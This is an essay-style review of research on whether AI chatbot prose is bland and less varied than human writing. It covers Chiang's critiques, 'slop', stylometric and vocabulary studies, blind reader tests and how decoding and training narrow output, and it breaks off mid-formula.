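Chiang's 2023 essay on the blurry JPEG disputes some people's suggestion that a language model could write the boilerplate and leave the creative parts to the writer. Chiang objects that writers learn how prose conveys meaning by spending hours on unoriginal work, choosing words and rearranging sentences. He argues that students who never write the essays we have all read before won't gain the skills to write something new.

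He also denies that a chatbot's output is like a person's first draft. A person's draft expresses an original idea poorly, and the writer's dissatisfaction with the gap between what it says and what they meant to say guides the rewriting. A writer who starts from a chatbot's clear statement of an unoriginal idea doesn't have that guidance.

The argument about practice doesn't depend on blandness, since a student who handed in brilliant chatbot essays would miss the same practice. The argument about dissatisfaction is strongest for a writer who doesn't yet have an idea, because a clear draft can hide that the idea is missing. Someone who already has a view about the pool can be as dissatisfied with a chatbot's draft as with their own, and may work out what they think by disagreeing with it.

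A year after the JPEG essay, Chiang (2024) took up blandness directly in *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, which describes art as the result of many choices. A writer makes a choice about almost every word, so a 10,000-word story takes something like 10,000 choices. Someone who types a 100-word prompt has made about 100, and the program has to fill in the rest.

Chiang mentions two ways a chatbot can make the choices that go into a story. One is to average the choices other writers have made. He says this average amounts to "the least interesting choices possible," which is why AI text is often bland. The other is to imitate one writer, which makes the story derivative.

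Chiang's count of choices fairly describes how little the user contributes. But his explanation by averaging has the same weakness as the blurry JPEG comparison, because sampled text is not an average. The count implies that the model's defaults determine whatever the user leaves open. If the defaults are dull, the story will be dull, but Chiang's argument doesn't show that the defaults have to be dull.

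Chiang allows for users who make more of the choices. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with the image program DALL-E 2 to get 20 for an exhibition, and Chiang accepts that a person with such fine control could deserve to be called an artist. He doubts that AI companies want to build products that demand so much work. In an interview published by TU Dresden, he says that generative AI is all about small inputs and big outputs, and calls this "a dilution of intention". Wong (2024) replied in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* that AI art is real but not revolutionary.

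In the 2024 essay, Chiang also complains that nobody means what a chatbot writes. He argues that language requires an intention to communicate, which ChatGPT lacks. "I'm sorry" is one of the least original things a person can say, yet it is valuable if sincere. Chiang discusses a Google advertisement in which a father uses the chatbot Gemini to write his daughter's fan letter to an Olympic athlete. The girl's own letter would probably have looked like countless others, but it would have mattered because it was heartfelt.

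In both examples the wording is predictable, but better wording would not help. Chiang may be right that such messages need a sincere author, but sincerity doesn't make them less predictable.

### Averages in the press, and "slop"

By 2025, worried essays about AI and writing had become a genre. Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle* calls it the "AI-and-I essay" and counts more than a dozen in the New Yorker between April and July. In one of them, *A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts*, Chayka (2025) calls AI "a technology of averages" whose answers tend towards consensus in both prose and ideas.

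Chayka's clearest example of generic content comes from a Cornell experiment on people writing with AI suggestions. An AI-generated essay about chicken biryani was likely to leave out ingredients such as nutmeg and lemon pickle and refer instead to "rich flavors and spices," a phrase that could describe hundreds of dishes.

Chayka also argues that average prose may be harmful. The novelist Vauhini Vara told him that its mediocrity makes it seem safe while it reinforces the dominant culture. Chayka came across a user who had asked Meta's chatbot whether AI might one day surpass human intelligence. The chatbot listed four future scenarios, all of them positive. A single answer is weak evidence about Meta's chatbot, but it shows that neutral-sounding text can be slanted.

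Many people now call unwanted AI text "slop". Oxford's dictionary makers shortlisted the word for 2024 word of the year, reporting a 332 per cent rise in its use, and Merriam-Webster chose it for 2025. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people with expertise in writing, language technology or philosophy what it meant. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors, seven repetition and three tone. The word therefore covers more than blandness, including factual errors such as the well-known recommendation to put glue on pizza.

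Shaib and her colleagues then had three professional copy-editors mark faults in news articles and in answers to search queries. For each pair of editors, between 64 and 80 per cent of the highlighted passages in the articles overlapped. But the editors agreed little more than chance would predict on whether a whole text was slop. The more faults they marked in a text, the more likely they were to call it slop, and irrelevance was the best single predictor. Language models could not replace the editors. GPT-5, given the same guide, labelled 8 per cent of the texts slop, compared with about 34 per cent for the editors.

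### What researchers can count

Other researchers count features of style, which doesn't require agreement on what good writing is. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, collected thousands of English texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic papers. They gave each model about 500 words of a text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author had written next.

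One study compared human and model writing on 66 lexical, grammatical and rhetorical features. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as people did. It used 2.1 times as many nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". A program given only the feature counts misclassified 9.8 per cent of the human texts as a model's. The base models' counts were much closer to those of human writing, which suggests that the style comes from post-training.

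*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) made similar comparisons with more models. It compared each model's deviation with the normal difference between two consecutive passages by the same person, since people's style also varies. The models again tended towards dense, informational prose, though some much more than others.

Linguists call such prose dense because it packs many nouns into a sentence, even if it tells the reader little. "The facilitation of community engagement" contains three nouns but leaves out what anyone did. Models' prose can therefore be dense in this sense and still contain too little information, as copy-editors complain. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) also found that people have difficulty reading AI text partly because it stacks nouns and gives inanimate subjects verbs meant for living things.

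The vocabulary is distinctive too. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23 per cent of its texts. These words are surprising by the standards of human writing and become predictable only to someone who has read a lot of chatbot text, so two readers could disagree about whether a paragraph's wording is fresh and both be right. Reinhart and colleagues point out that many of the overused words would be unremarkable in a novel but are conspicuous in a news report.

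The same kind of vocabulary has spread through scientific papers. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) studied 15.1 million abstracts and projected how often each word would have appeared in 2024 if earlier trends had continued. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The words that surged in 2024 were almost all stylistic, and two-thirds of those were verbs, whereas the words that surged during the pandemic were about new subjects, such as "remdesivir". Kobak and colleagues concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts from 2024.

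That is a minimum, because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of the telltale words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, therefore improved the calculation. Let q be the share of abstracts that contain a word and p the share that the old trend predicts. The earlier method took q − p as the minimum share of abstracts that a model had edited. But an abstract that would have contained the word anyway can't reveal any editing, so a better minimum is

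(q − p) / (1 − p)

In December 2025, 50 per cent of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33 per cent. The old method takes the difference, 17 per cent, as the minimum share of abstracts written with a language model's help. The new method divides that difference by the 67 per cent of abstracts expected not to contain the word, which raises the minimum to 25 per cent. Using many words at once and the full text of the papers, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 89 per cent of papers published that month showed signs of a language model's help. The estimate includes light editing, and it assumes that scientists' own vocabulary would have followed the old trend. It also doesn't measure blandness, since few readers would object to a word like "these", even though it is a useful marker of AI editing.

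Sentence structure can repeat even when the words don't. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024), Shaib, Elazar and colleagues searched for templates, sequences of parts of speech that recur across a collection of texts. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" follow the same template and share only the word "a". On average, 95 per cent of models' summaries of film reviews contained a common six-word template, compared with 38 per cent of human texts. Changing the temperature made almost no difference.

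Length accounts for some of the gap, since a longer text has more chances to contain a template. Per word, GPT-4o's summaries had about as many templates as the human-written ones, while Llama 3 70B's had nearly four times as many as the human-written ones. A template also isn't always a fault. In reviews of medical evidence, where the format is rigid, 83 per cent of the human texts contained one, close to the models' 88 per cent.

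### Detail, opinion and voice

Studies from 2026 give mixed results on how varied chatbot wording is. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that models used a smaller vocabulary than people and wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times, compared with 870 times in its large collection of human texts. But in the largest group of texts in *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, models scored almost twice as high as people for the range of vocabulary within a text. These findings are compatible because the first is about whole collections and the second is about single texts.

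Some evidence suggests that models remove detail. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that dates were more typical of human-written papers, and that models often deleted references when asked to improve a text. But the overall differences were modest. The researchers' statistical model correctly distinguished a human text from one modified by a language model about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

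Models also make essays less personal. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with language models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves, and a third more adjectives. Even when the researchers asked for minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent, while people revising essays typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5 per cent. The models were replacing arguments from personal experience with impersonal ones. But an essay can express strong opinions without using "I", so the drop in pronouns doesn't prove that the opinions were lost.

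Chatbot fiction may seem bland because it makes its point of view too obvious, leaving readers little to work out. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared long stories by people and by models. The models' stories explained their themes too much and favoured tidy, single-strand plots, while the human stories left the characters' choices more morally ambiguous.

Each chatbot also has its own writing habits, which is hard to explain if chatbots merely average the Web. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had six models write reviews in the style of particular people. When the researchers plotted the reviews by similarity, each model's reviews formed a separate cluster. Scientific American calls such styles "idiolects" and suggests that models may develop them partly by priming themselves with words they have already used.

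The styles also change with new versions. Mansfield and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o expressed more approval and admiration than human writers, while GPT-5's emotional language was flatter. Text can have a recognisable style and still be bland, as letters from a bank often are.

### Blind tests with readers

An early test with poetry found that readers preferred a chatbot's poems to human ones when they didn't know which were which, though one might expect the reverse if chatbot text is bland. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) showed 1,634 people poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, together with imitations by GPT-3.5. The participants identified the source correctly 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

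Another 696 people rated the imitations higher, on average, than the real poems for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggested that the imitations were easier to understand, and that people who seldom read poetry mistook the difficulty of the real poems for a machine's incoherence. The model is long out of date, but the explanation could apply to any chatbot that writes clearly.

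A later test compared readers with and without literary training. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) paid 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the style and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain.

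The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of passages without knowing their source. The writers never judged their own passages. The table shows how often each group judged the AI passage better written. The figures for the prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios in the paper.

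| Readers | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers | about 57% | 70% |

Trained writers clearly disliked the passages models produced from a prompt, but general readers slightly preferred them to the experts' work. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned models' passages to the experts'. An AI detector flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Among the trained writers, the more detectable a prompted passage was, the less they liked it. The density of clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of that effect, so clichés were apparently only a small part of what put them off.

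The result counts against the view that language models can only write blandly, because both sets of GPT-4o passages came from the same base model and the same kind of chatbot training. It counts less against Chiang's claim that imitating one writer produces derivative work. Every passage in the test was an imitation, written from a description of a passage by the real author, so the contestants chose the wording but not the events. The test can therefore show that a model's wording need not be bland, but not whether the model would think of anything interesting to write about. The human writers were imitating too, so the test didn't compare AI with their own best work.

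Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz in the New York Times, in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI passages with human ones and 54 per cent preferred the AI text. Readers chose to take the quiz, so the sample isn't necessarily representative, despite its size. The professional writers who judged phrases for Saakyan and colleagues were more critical.

### How a bland text can win

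Readers can prefer a bland text in a blind test even if none of them likes it best. Suppose there are three distinctive stories, one gothic, one comic and one experimental, and a bland story that offends nobody. A different third of the readers gives each distinctive story 10 out of 10, and the rest give it 3. Everyone gives the bland story 6.

The bland story beats each distinctive story by two votes to one and has a higher average score, 6 against 5.3. Yet it is nobody's favourite, and if each reader could choose their own story, the average score would be 10. A company that wants one chatbot to suit everybody has a reason to offer the bland story. Chayka suspects OpenAI of something similar, since more people will pay for a chatbot if more people find its output acceptable.

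In the fiction test, general readers agreed on which passage was better written barely more than chance would predict, whereas the trained writers agreed moderately well. Differences in taste or careless answers could explain the low agreement among general readers.

Experience may also matter, since readers who have seen "tapestry" in a hundred chatbot texts will react differently from those seeing it for the first time. The trained writers penalised passages that a detector could recognise, and the general readers did not. The writers may have been quicker to notice the models' habits, or they may have had different standards.

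Blind tests can't address the complaint that nobody means what a chatbot writes, because they hide the author. Readers in a blind test might well prefer Gemini's fan letter to the girl's, but the athlete would presumably still want the girl's. In Porter and Machery's study, people rated poems lower when told that AI had written them. More ratings won't settle whether that is prejudice. Some would say it is, since the words were the same, but if a poem is partly an act of communication, as Chiang believes, then its author is a legitimate reason to value it more or less.

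In the TU Dresden interview, Chiang imagines a machine that produces a new and profoundly moving image every time someone presses a button. He doubts anyone could respond with rapture to every image. A blind test that compares passages two at a time mostly measures how people respond to the first few outputs, but someone who asks the same chatbot for a bedtime story every evening will soon have heard fifty.

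## Whether models vary less than people do

Anyone who claims that models vary less than people needs human texts for comparison, and the choice of texts can decide the result. For example, fifty bedtime stories from one chatbot may sound alike, but fifty from one parent may sound alike too.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose 100 people each have a favourite metaphor for time, which they give whenever they are asked for one, and these favourites vary a great deal from person to person. A model that gives a dozen different metaphors in 100 attempts varies less than the group but more than any one person in it.

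| Comparison | What it can tell us |
|---|---|
| One model many times, many people once each | What happens when a crowd relies on one chatbot |
| Many models once each, many people once each | Whether a crowd could regain its variety by using different chatbots |
| One model many times, one person many times | Whether a model repeats itself more than a person does |

Comparing a model with one person is difficult because people remember what they have already said. A parent who told a story about a lost bear last night will pick another one tonight, but a chatbot usually doesn't remember earlier conversations. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* compares one model with many people, on the grounds that most people hear from many other people but consult the same model.

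The comparison also has to be between responses to the same request. Suppose that people and a model each write ten essays on each of ten topics. Two essays on different topics have an average distance in meaning of 0.9, whoever wrote them. Two essays on the same topic have an average distance of 0.3 if people wrote them and 0.15 if the model did, so the model's essays vary half as much within a topic. But only 9 per cent of pairs share a topic, so the difference almost disappears in the average over all pairs, which is 0.845 for people and 0.832 for the model. A similar effect may explain why the human and model essays in *emb-diversity* had nearly the same average distance.

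A fair comparison also needs answers of similar length. In the multilingual study, models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and people's averaged 585. When the researchers cut every answer to its first 500 characters, the gap between models and people in shared wording barely changed. They admit that this check is crude, because it mostly compares complete human answers with the openings of the models' answers.

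A fair comparison should also give people and models the same information. College applicants write admissions essays about their own lives, which differ from one another. A model that receives only the essay question has to invent a life, and its essays may be alike partly because it gets the same information each time.

Finally, researchers need to ensure that humans wrote the human texts, which is becoming harder. For their reanalysis of earlier research, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected crowd workers' answers to three requests. They suspected that language models had written most of these answers, and left them out. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) compares essays by GPT-5-mini only with those of people who applied to college in 2022 or earlier. Older texts were written without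 AI help, but a model may have trained on them if they are public.

### One model, many answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations with a chatbot. They collected 50 answers to each request from each model, at temperature 1. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

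Jiang and colleagues collected no answers from people, so their study can show that a model's answers are alike, but not that they are more alike than people's. They note that the figure for different requests is not a matched baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be similar, whoever writes them, because they share a subject and a language.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for a stricter reference point. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they measured the similarity between pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as calling time a river and calling it a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Depending on how the researchers separated the ideas, between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, so a high score does not prove that two answers share an idea. However, pairs in the original study scored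 above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

A count of the ideas is easier to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another language model label what each answer compared time to. The answers contained one dominant idea and many rare ones. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them, and in 90.2 per cent of the answers from the 43 older models. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of metaphors, the river and the weaver, but the weaver appeared in only 13.6 per cent of the newer models' answers and 3.3 per cent of the older models' answers.

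Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the river result makes models look more uniform than they usually are. Without a comparable figure for people, even 80 per cent is weak evidence that models vary less. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and most people would presumably give the same answer, "bee", if they had to complete the phrase "as busy as a".

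*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* gives a figure for people, though for a different set of requests. It compares 23 models that anyone can download with volunteers who had answered the same 390 requests in 13 languages. Each request had about three human answers.

| Two answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
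| From different people | 0.657 |

Answers from one model were more alike than answers from different people in all 13 languages. This held with three embedding models and with a count of shared four-character sequences. On average, people's answers were even less alike than the model answers expressing different ideas that Schaeffer and colleagues examined. The comparison is rough because the requests were different, but it suggests that models may share a style as well as ideas.

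### Models from different companies

Users could restore some variety by switching between chatbots if chatbots differed as much as people do. Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers asked for a short description of a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in China and the United States, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising". Two models from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

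Despite such matches, the models were recognisably different. Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each request and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about eight models. They would all have come from one model if each had kept entirely to its own kind of answer. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would have come from about 22 if the answers did not differ systematically between models. Nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 people.

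Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models, each from a different company. One test asks for creative uses of an everyday object, such as a fork. Another gives a starting word and asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. The third asks for ten words as unrelated as possible. The table shows the average distance in meaning between two respondents' answers, where 0 means the answers were the same.

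| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models scored slightly higher than people for originality on two of the tests and slightly lower on the word chain. A person who saw only one model's list of uses for a fork would have had no reason to call it dull, but another model's list was likely to be similar.

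The models at first described each use at greater length than people did, so Wenger and Kenett reworded the request until the lengths were close. When they compared only one-word uses, the gap narrowed to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. They also compared their participants with people who had taken the tests in person before chatbots were common, and found broadly similar variety.

Models from one company varied about as much as models from different companies. In a comparison with more objects, the average distance was 0.441 among five of Meta's Llama models and 0.445 among models from different companies. With so few models, the test could easily have missed a real difference. In the multilingual study, switching models added more variety than asking the same model again, but two models were still more alike than two people.

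### Plots, essays and reviews

Creativity tests produce short lists, which are weak evidence about stories. Xu, Jojic and colleagues studied plots in *Echoes in AI* (2025). In one example, they gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. GPT-4 wrote 100 endings, none of which resembled Kafka's. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 endings mentioned a bakery.

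To measure such echoes, Xu and colleagues split 100 stories into about 3,700 segments. They cut each story off at different points, had a model continue it many times from each cut, and asked GPT-4 whether each continuation contained a plot element like the one in the segment. If *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of continuations that repeat segment *i* when the model has seen only the first *j* segments, the segment's score is

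−Σ λʲ log *p*ᵢⱼ / Σ λʲ, for *j* from 1 to *i* − 1

An element that appears in half of the continuations adds 0.69 to this average, and one that appears in 1 out of 100 adds 4.6. Early cuts count for more because λ is less than 1. An event is especially unoriginal if the model comes up with the same event after seeing only the opening.

Segments of GPT-4's and Llama 3's stories often recurred in other continuations, including those by the other model, while segments of human stories, which came from Reddit and from plot summaries of television episodes, rarely did. People also tended to find a segment less surprising the more it recurred, though the correlation was moderate, and the segments that recurred most tended to be bland or easy to predict.

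Xu and colleagues scored both the human and the model stories against continuations by models, however, and didn't compare people with each other. The result shows that models seldom arrive at the plots people write, which could be true even if people's plots were all alike. If 100 people finished Kafka's story, some of them would surely have the policeman give directions too.

Moon, Green and Kushlev (2025) compared collections of human and GPT-4 writing. They analysed 2,200 college admissions essays and measured how many new ideas each additional essay added to its collection. Human essays added more than GPT-4's did. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), the researchers also changed the prompts and settings to try to make GPT-4's essays more varied, but remained concerned about a loss of diversity across the population. Dhingra notes that as the collections grew,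 the number of new ideas per essay also fell faster for GPT-4 than for people.

A small sample can hide a difference in variety. If a model draws each essay's main idea at random from 20 possibilities and people draw theirs from 200, ten essays by the model will contain about eight different ideas, and ten by people will contain nearly ten. In a hundred essays each, the model will produce about 20 ideas and people about 79. An admissions officer, who reads many essays, would therefore notice the difference long before an applicant who sees only a few.

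It is harder to say how much of the gap in admissions essays comes from the applicants' different lives. The result also depends on how variety is measured. In later work on applicants' personal statements, *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that language models make wording more varied but ideas more alike.

Model output can also be compared with the writing that the model learned from. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) defines "generative monoculture" as a narrowing of some attribute between the training data and the model's output. For book reviews, the attribute was how positive the review was. Wu and colleagues compared model reviews with readers' reviews on Goodreads, which were probably in the training data, and found that the models' verdicts covered a narrower range. One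 of their comparisons uses an average for each book, so it can show that models treat good and bad books too similarly, but not whether they lose the disagreement among readers of the same book.

### Maths problems, feedback and climate policy

Models also cover a narrower range than people on practical tasks. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) had six models write maths problems and comments on pupils' essays. The human texts were 1,477 problems from an American school curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers. The researchers removed any texts that were wrong or irrelevant, then compared equal numbers of human and model texts.

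The models' maths problems shared more wording with one another than the human-written problems did, with Self-BLEU scores 73 to 136 per cent higher. Their essay comments scored 45 to 98 per cent higher than the teachers' on the same measure. The models' texts were also more similar in meaning, by 41 to 112 per cent for the problems and 27 to 50 per cent for the comments.

The maths comparison probably put the models at a greater disadvantage than the comparison of essay comments did. The curriculum's problems came from the ends of different lessons, and their writers presumably tried not to repeat themselves. The models received the same summary of a whole unit each time and wrote each problem without seeing the others. Names and numbers also affected the result. When Tan and colleagues replaced them with labels such as "whole number", the models' Self-BLEU was only about 25 to 56 per cent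 above the human score. For the comments, the models, like the teachers, responded to each pupil's essay, and there was still a clear gap.

The researchers also sorted the texts by what pupils had to do. The models exaggerated what was already common in human teaching. About 49 per cent of the human maths problems required a calculation, compared with 81 per cent of the models'. Problems that required pupils to analyse someone's reasoning or to connect two representations, such as an equation and a graph, each made up less than 1 per cent of the models' output. Among the essay comments, 48 per cent of the teachers' and 73 per cent of the models' called for a mechanical fix.

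In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) looked for the same kind of exaggeration in policy advice. They asked 29 models for solutions to climate change, posing 64 versions of the question 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. They compared chatbots with base models, not with people, so the results show only what post-training changed.

Mentions of renewable energy increased the most. Their odds of appearing were about 45 times higher in large chatbots than in small base models. If a small base model mentioned renewable energy in 10 per cent of its answers, a large chatbot would mention it in about 83 per cent. Social and political change and alternative economic systems came up less often. In answers about poverty and homelessness, retraining and universal basic income became more common, while reform of landlords and pensions became less common. Peter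 and colleagues also cite work by Wright and colleagues, who found that the output of 27 models contained a narrower set of claims than basic web searches did.

### Whether prompts and settings close the gap

Raising the temperature, the obvious remedy, has had little success. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 together with min-p sampling, which discards any token much less likely than the most likely one. Even then, 81 per cent of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2 per cent were above 0.8. This is a weak test of sampling in general because, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, human ratings collected by the inventors of min-p show no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling.

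Rios-Sialer cites research in which a higher temperature increased incoherence more than novelty. Incoherent text can score as novel on measures of distance. In the multilingual study, two of the smallest models appeared unusually varied in some languages because their text was incoherent.

Instructions to be creative worked better but didn't close the gap with people. Wenger and Kenett told their seven models to think imaginatively, warned them that they were taking a creativity test and promised $200 for the highest score. The average distance on the test of uses for an object rose from 0.459 to 0.576, compared with 0.738 for people. Even an instruction to be "unoriginal, bland, and soulless" increased variety, to 0.492.

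Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor. In the strongest, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. By one measure, the number of separate directions in which a model's answers varied rose from 17.4 to 28.9. But when another language model sorted the answers by their main idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The most common idea did become less dominant, although many more answers could not be classified. Every answer used the same persona, which could replace one set of habits with another. Using a different persona for each answer would be more like asking many different people.

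When a model is asked for many answers at once, it can take its earlier answers into account as it writes the later ones. When Tan and colleagues asked for 20 varied responses together, the maths problems from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash were as varied as the human ones, or slightly more so, on three of four measures. The exception was Self-BLEU with the names and numbers left in. This is the clearest case of a model closing the gap with people, but the result didn't extend to essay comments. Across the models, these requests for variety reduced the share of calculation problems from 81 to 64 per cent, but the human share was 49.

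Peter and colleagues had chatbots brainstorm before choosing a climate solution. The chatbots then defaulted to renewable energy less often, but alternative economic systems remained rare and clean transport became rarer. A model trained specifically on climate questions gave a range of answers closer to that of the base models.

### Other languages and newer models

Most of this research is in English. The multilingual study covers 13 languages, but ten are European and none is from South Asia. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque, where people's answers were more alike.

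The Basque result probably reflects the models' weakness in the language rather than their originality. Basque was one of the three languages the models translated into worst. Across the study, a model that translated better into a language also tended to vary less when writing in it, even after the researchers excluded cases where the model often answered in the wrong language. If greater skill in a language causes a model to vary less, better models will vary even less, but the study only observed existing models and can't establish the cause.

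The problem seems to persist in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model, in line with the older result. In the teaching study, GPT-5.2's maths problems shared more wording with one another than those of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model. None of these studies compares people with the strongest models of late 2026.

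### When sameness is right

People want stories to vary and calculations to be consistent, but many requests call for both variety and consistency. Dhingra gives the example of someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The safe dose of a drug should be the same in every answer, but the answers should cover a wide range of treatments. Even a factual question can have more than one correct answer. "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" can be answered with Joe Biden or Donald Trump, depending on the date, so a model that always gives only one name is consistent but incomplete.

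Computer code usually just needs to work, and an individual user gains little from varied ways of writing it. But Wu and colleagues warn that if engineers at many companies receive similar code, their products may share a security flaw. Similarly, a single calculation exercise does a pupil no harm, but a teacher who takes every exercise from a chatbot may hardly ever ask the class to analyse an argument.

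Requests for stories and mottos often have no best answer for models to converge on. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of chatbot answers, and the judges often disagreed about which was better.

The climate questions are harder to classify. Many asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution, and if there are good reasons to prefer renewable energy, a model should presumably give that answer every time. Peter and colleagues accept that sameness is not a fault in itself, and that post-training may remove errors and abuse along with minority views. But they object that a problem like climate change needs several kinds of solution, and that people who rely on a chatbot may never hear of some of them.

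## Why chatbot answers converge

Answers from one chatbot are more alike than answers from different people, and so, to a lesser degree, are answers from different chatbots. Variety could be lost when a model learns from the Web, which is where a reader of the "blurry JPEG" and "stochastic parrot" critiques might look for the cause, or at any of several later steps before the text reaches the user. Some developers publish copies of a model from each stage of its training, so researchers can check when the variety disappears.

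| Possible cause | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Compressing or recombining Web text | Base models already give similar answers |
| Picking the likeliest tokens | The same model gives varied answers once the program samples |
| Imitating example answers | Variety falls when training on examples begins, and falls further if the examples are alike |
| Rewarding what raters like | Variety falls during training on rewards, and familiar answers gain the most |

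These causes can add up. A late stage of training can also bring out a preference that the base model already had, so the timing of a drop in variety doesn't fully establish its cause.

### Always choosing the likeliest text

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of picking tokens from GPT-2. One was beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones, so its output is close to the most likely text overall. Given the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search soon repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Given a report about stranded whales, it restated a single statistic in almost the same words. Each repetition made GPT-2 more likely to repeat the phrase again.

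The most likely text is unlike ordinary text, just as the most likely sequence of tosses of a biased coin is unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But a typical sequence contains about 40 tails, and 100 heads in a row will practically never occur. Human writing also regularly includes unlikely words. When Holtzman and colleagues plotted the probability of each token, human text moved between likely and unlikely tokens, while text generated by beam search stayed with likely ones.

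Sampling from all the tokens failed in the opposite way and produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". GPT-2 gave each of tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens a tiny probability, and these probabilities added up. If such tokens have a combined probability of 2 per cent at every step, a 200-token passage has about a 2 per cent chance of avoiding them all. Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p sampling to exclude these tokens.

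Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the training instead, arguing that learning to predict text leaves a model giving too much probability to repetition and common words. They trained the model to give such tokens less probability, and its text became less dull and repetitive even when the program searched for the likeliest text. Their argument is a version of the claim that learning to predict makes prose dull, but it concerns models of the GPT-2 generation, which got stuck in repetitive loops that are rare in today's chatbots.

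Decoding, the process of picking tokens, can't explain why current chatbots give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, and the answers were still alike. The models' probabilities must therefore be concentrated on a few kinds of answer.

### What rewards do to the probabilities

In the usual form of reward training, developers want answers with high rewards but don't want the model to drift too far from where it started. Let π_ref(y) be the probability of an answer y before this stage, π(y) its probability afterwards, and r(y) its reward. Training looks for the probabilities that maximise

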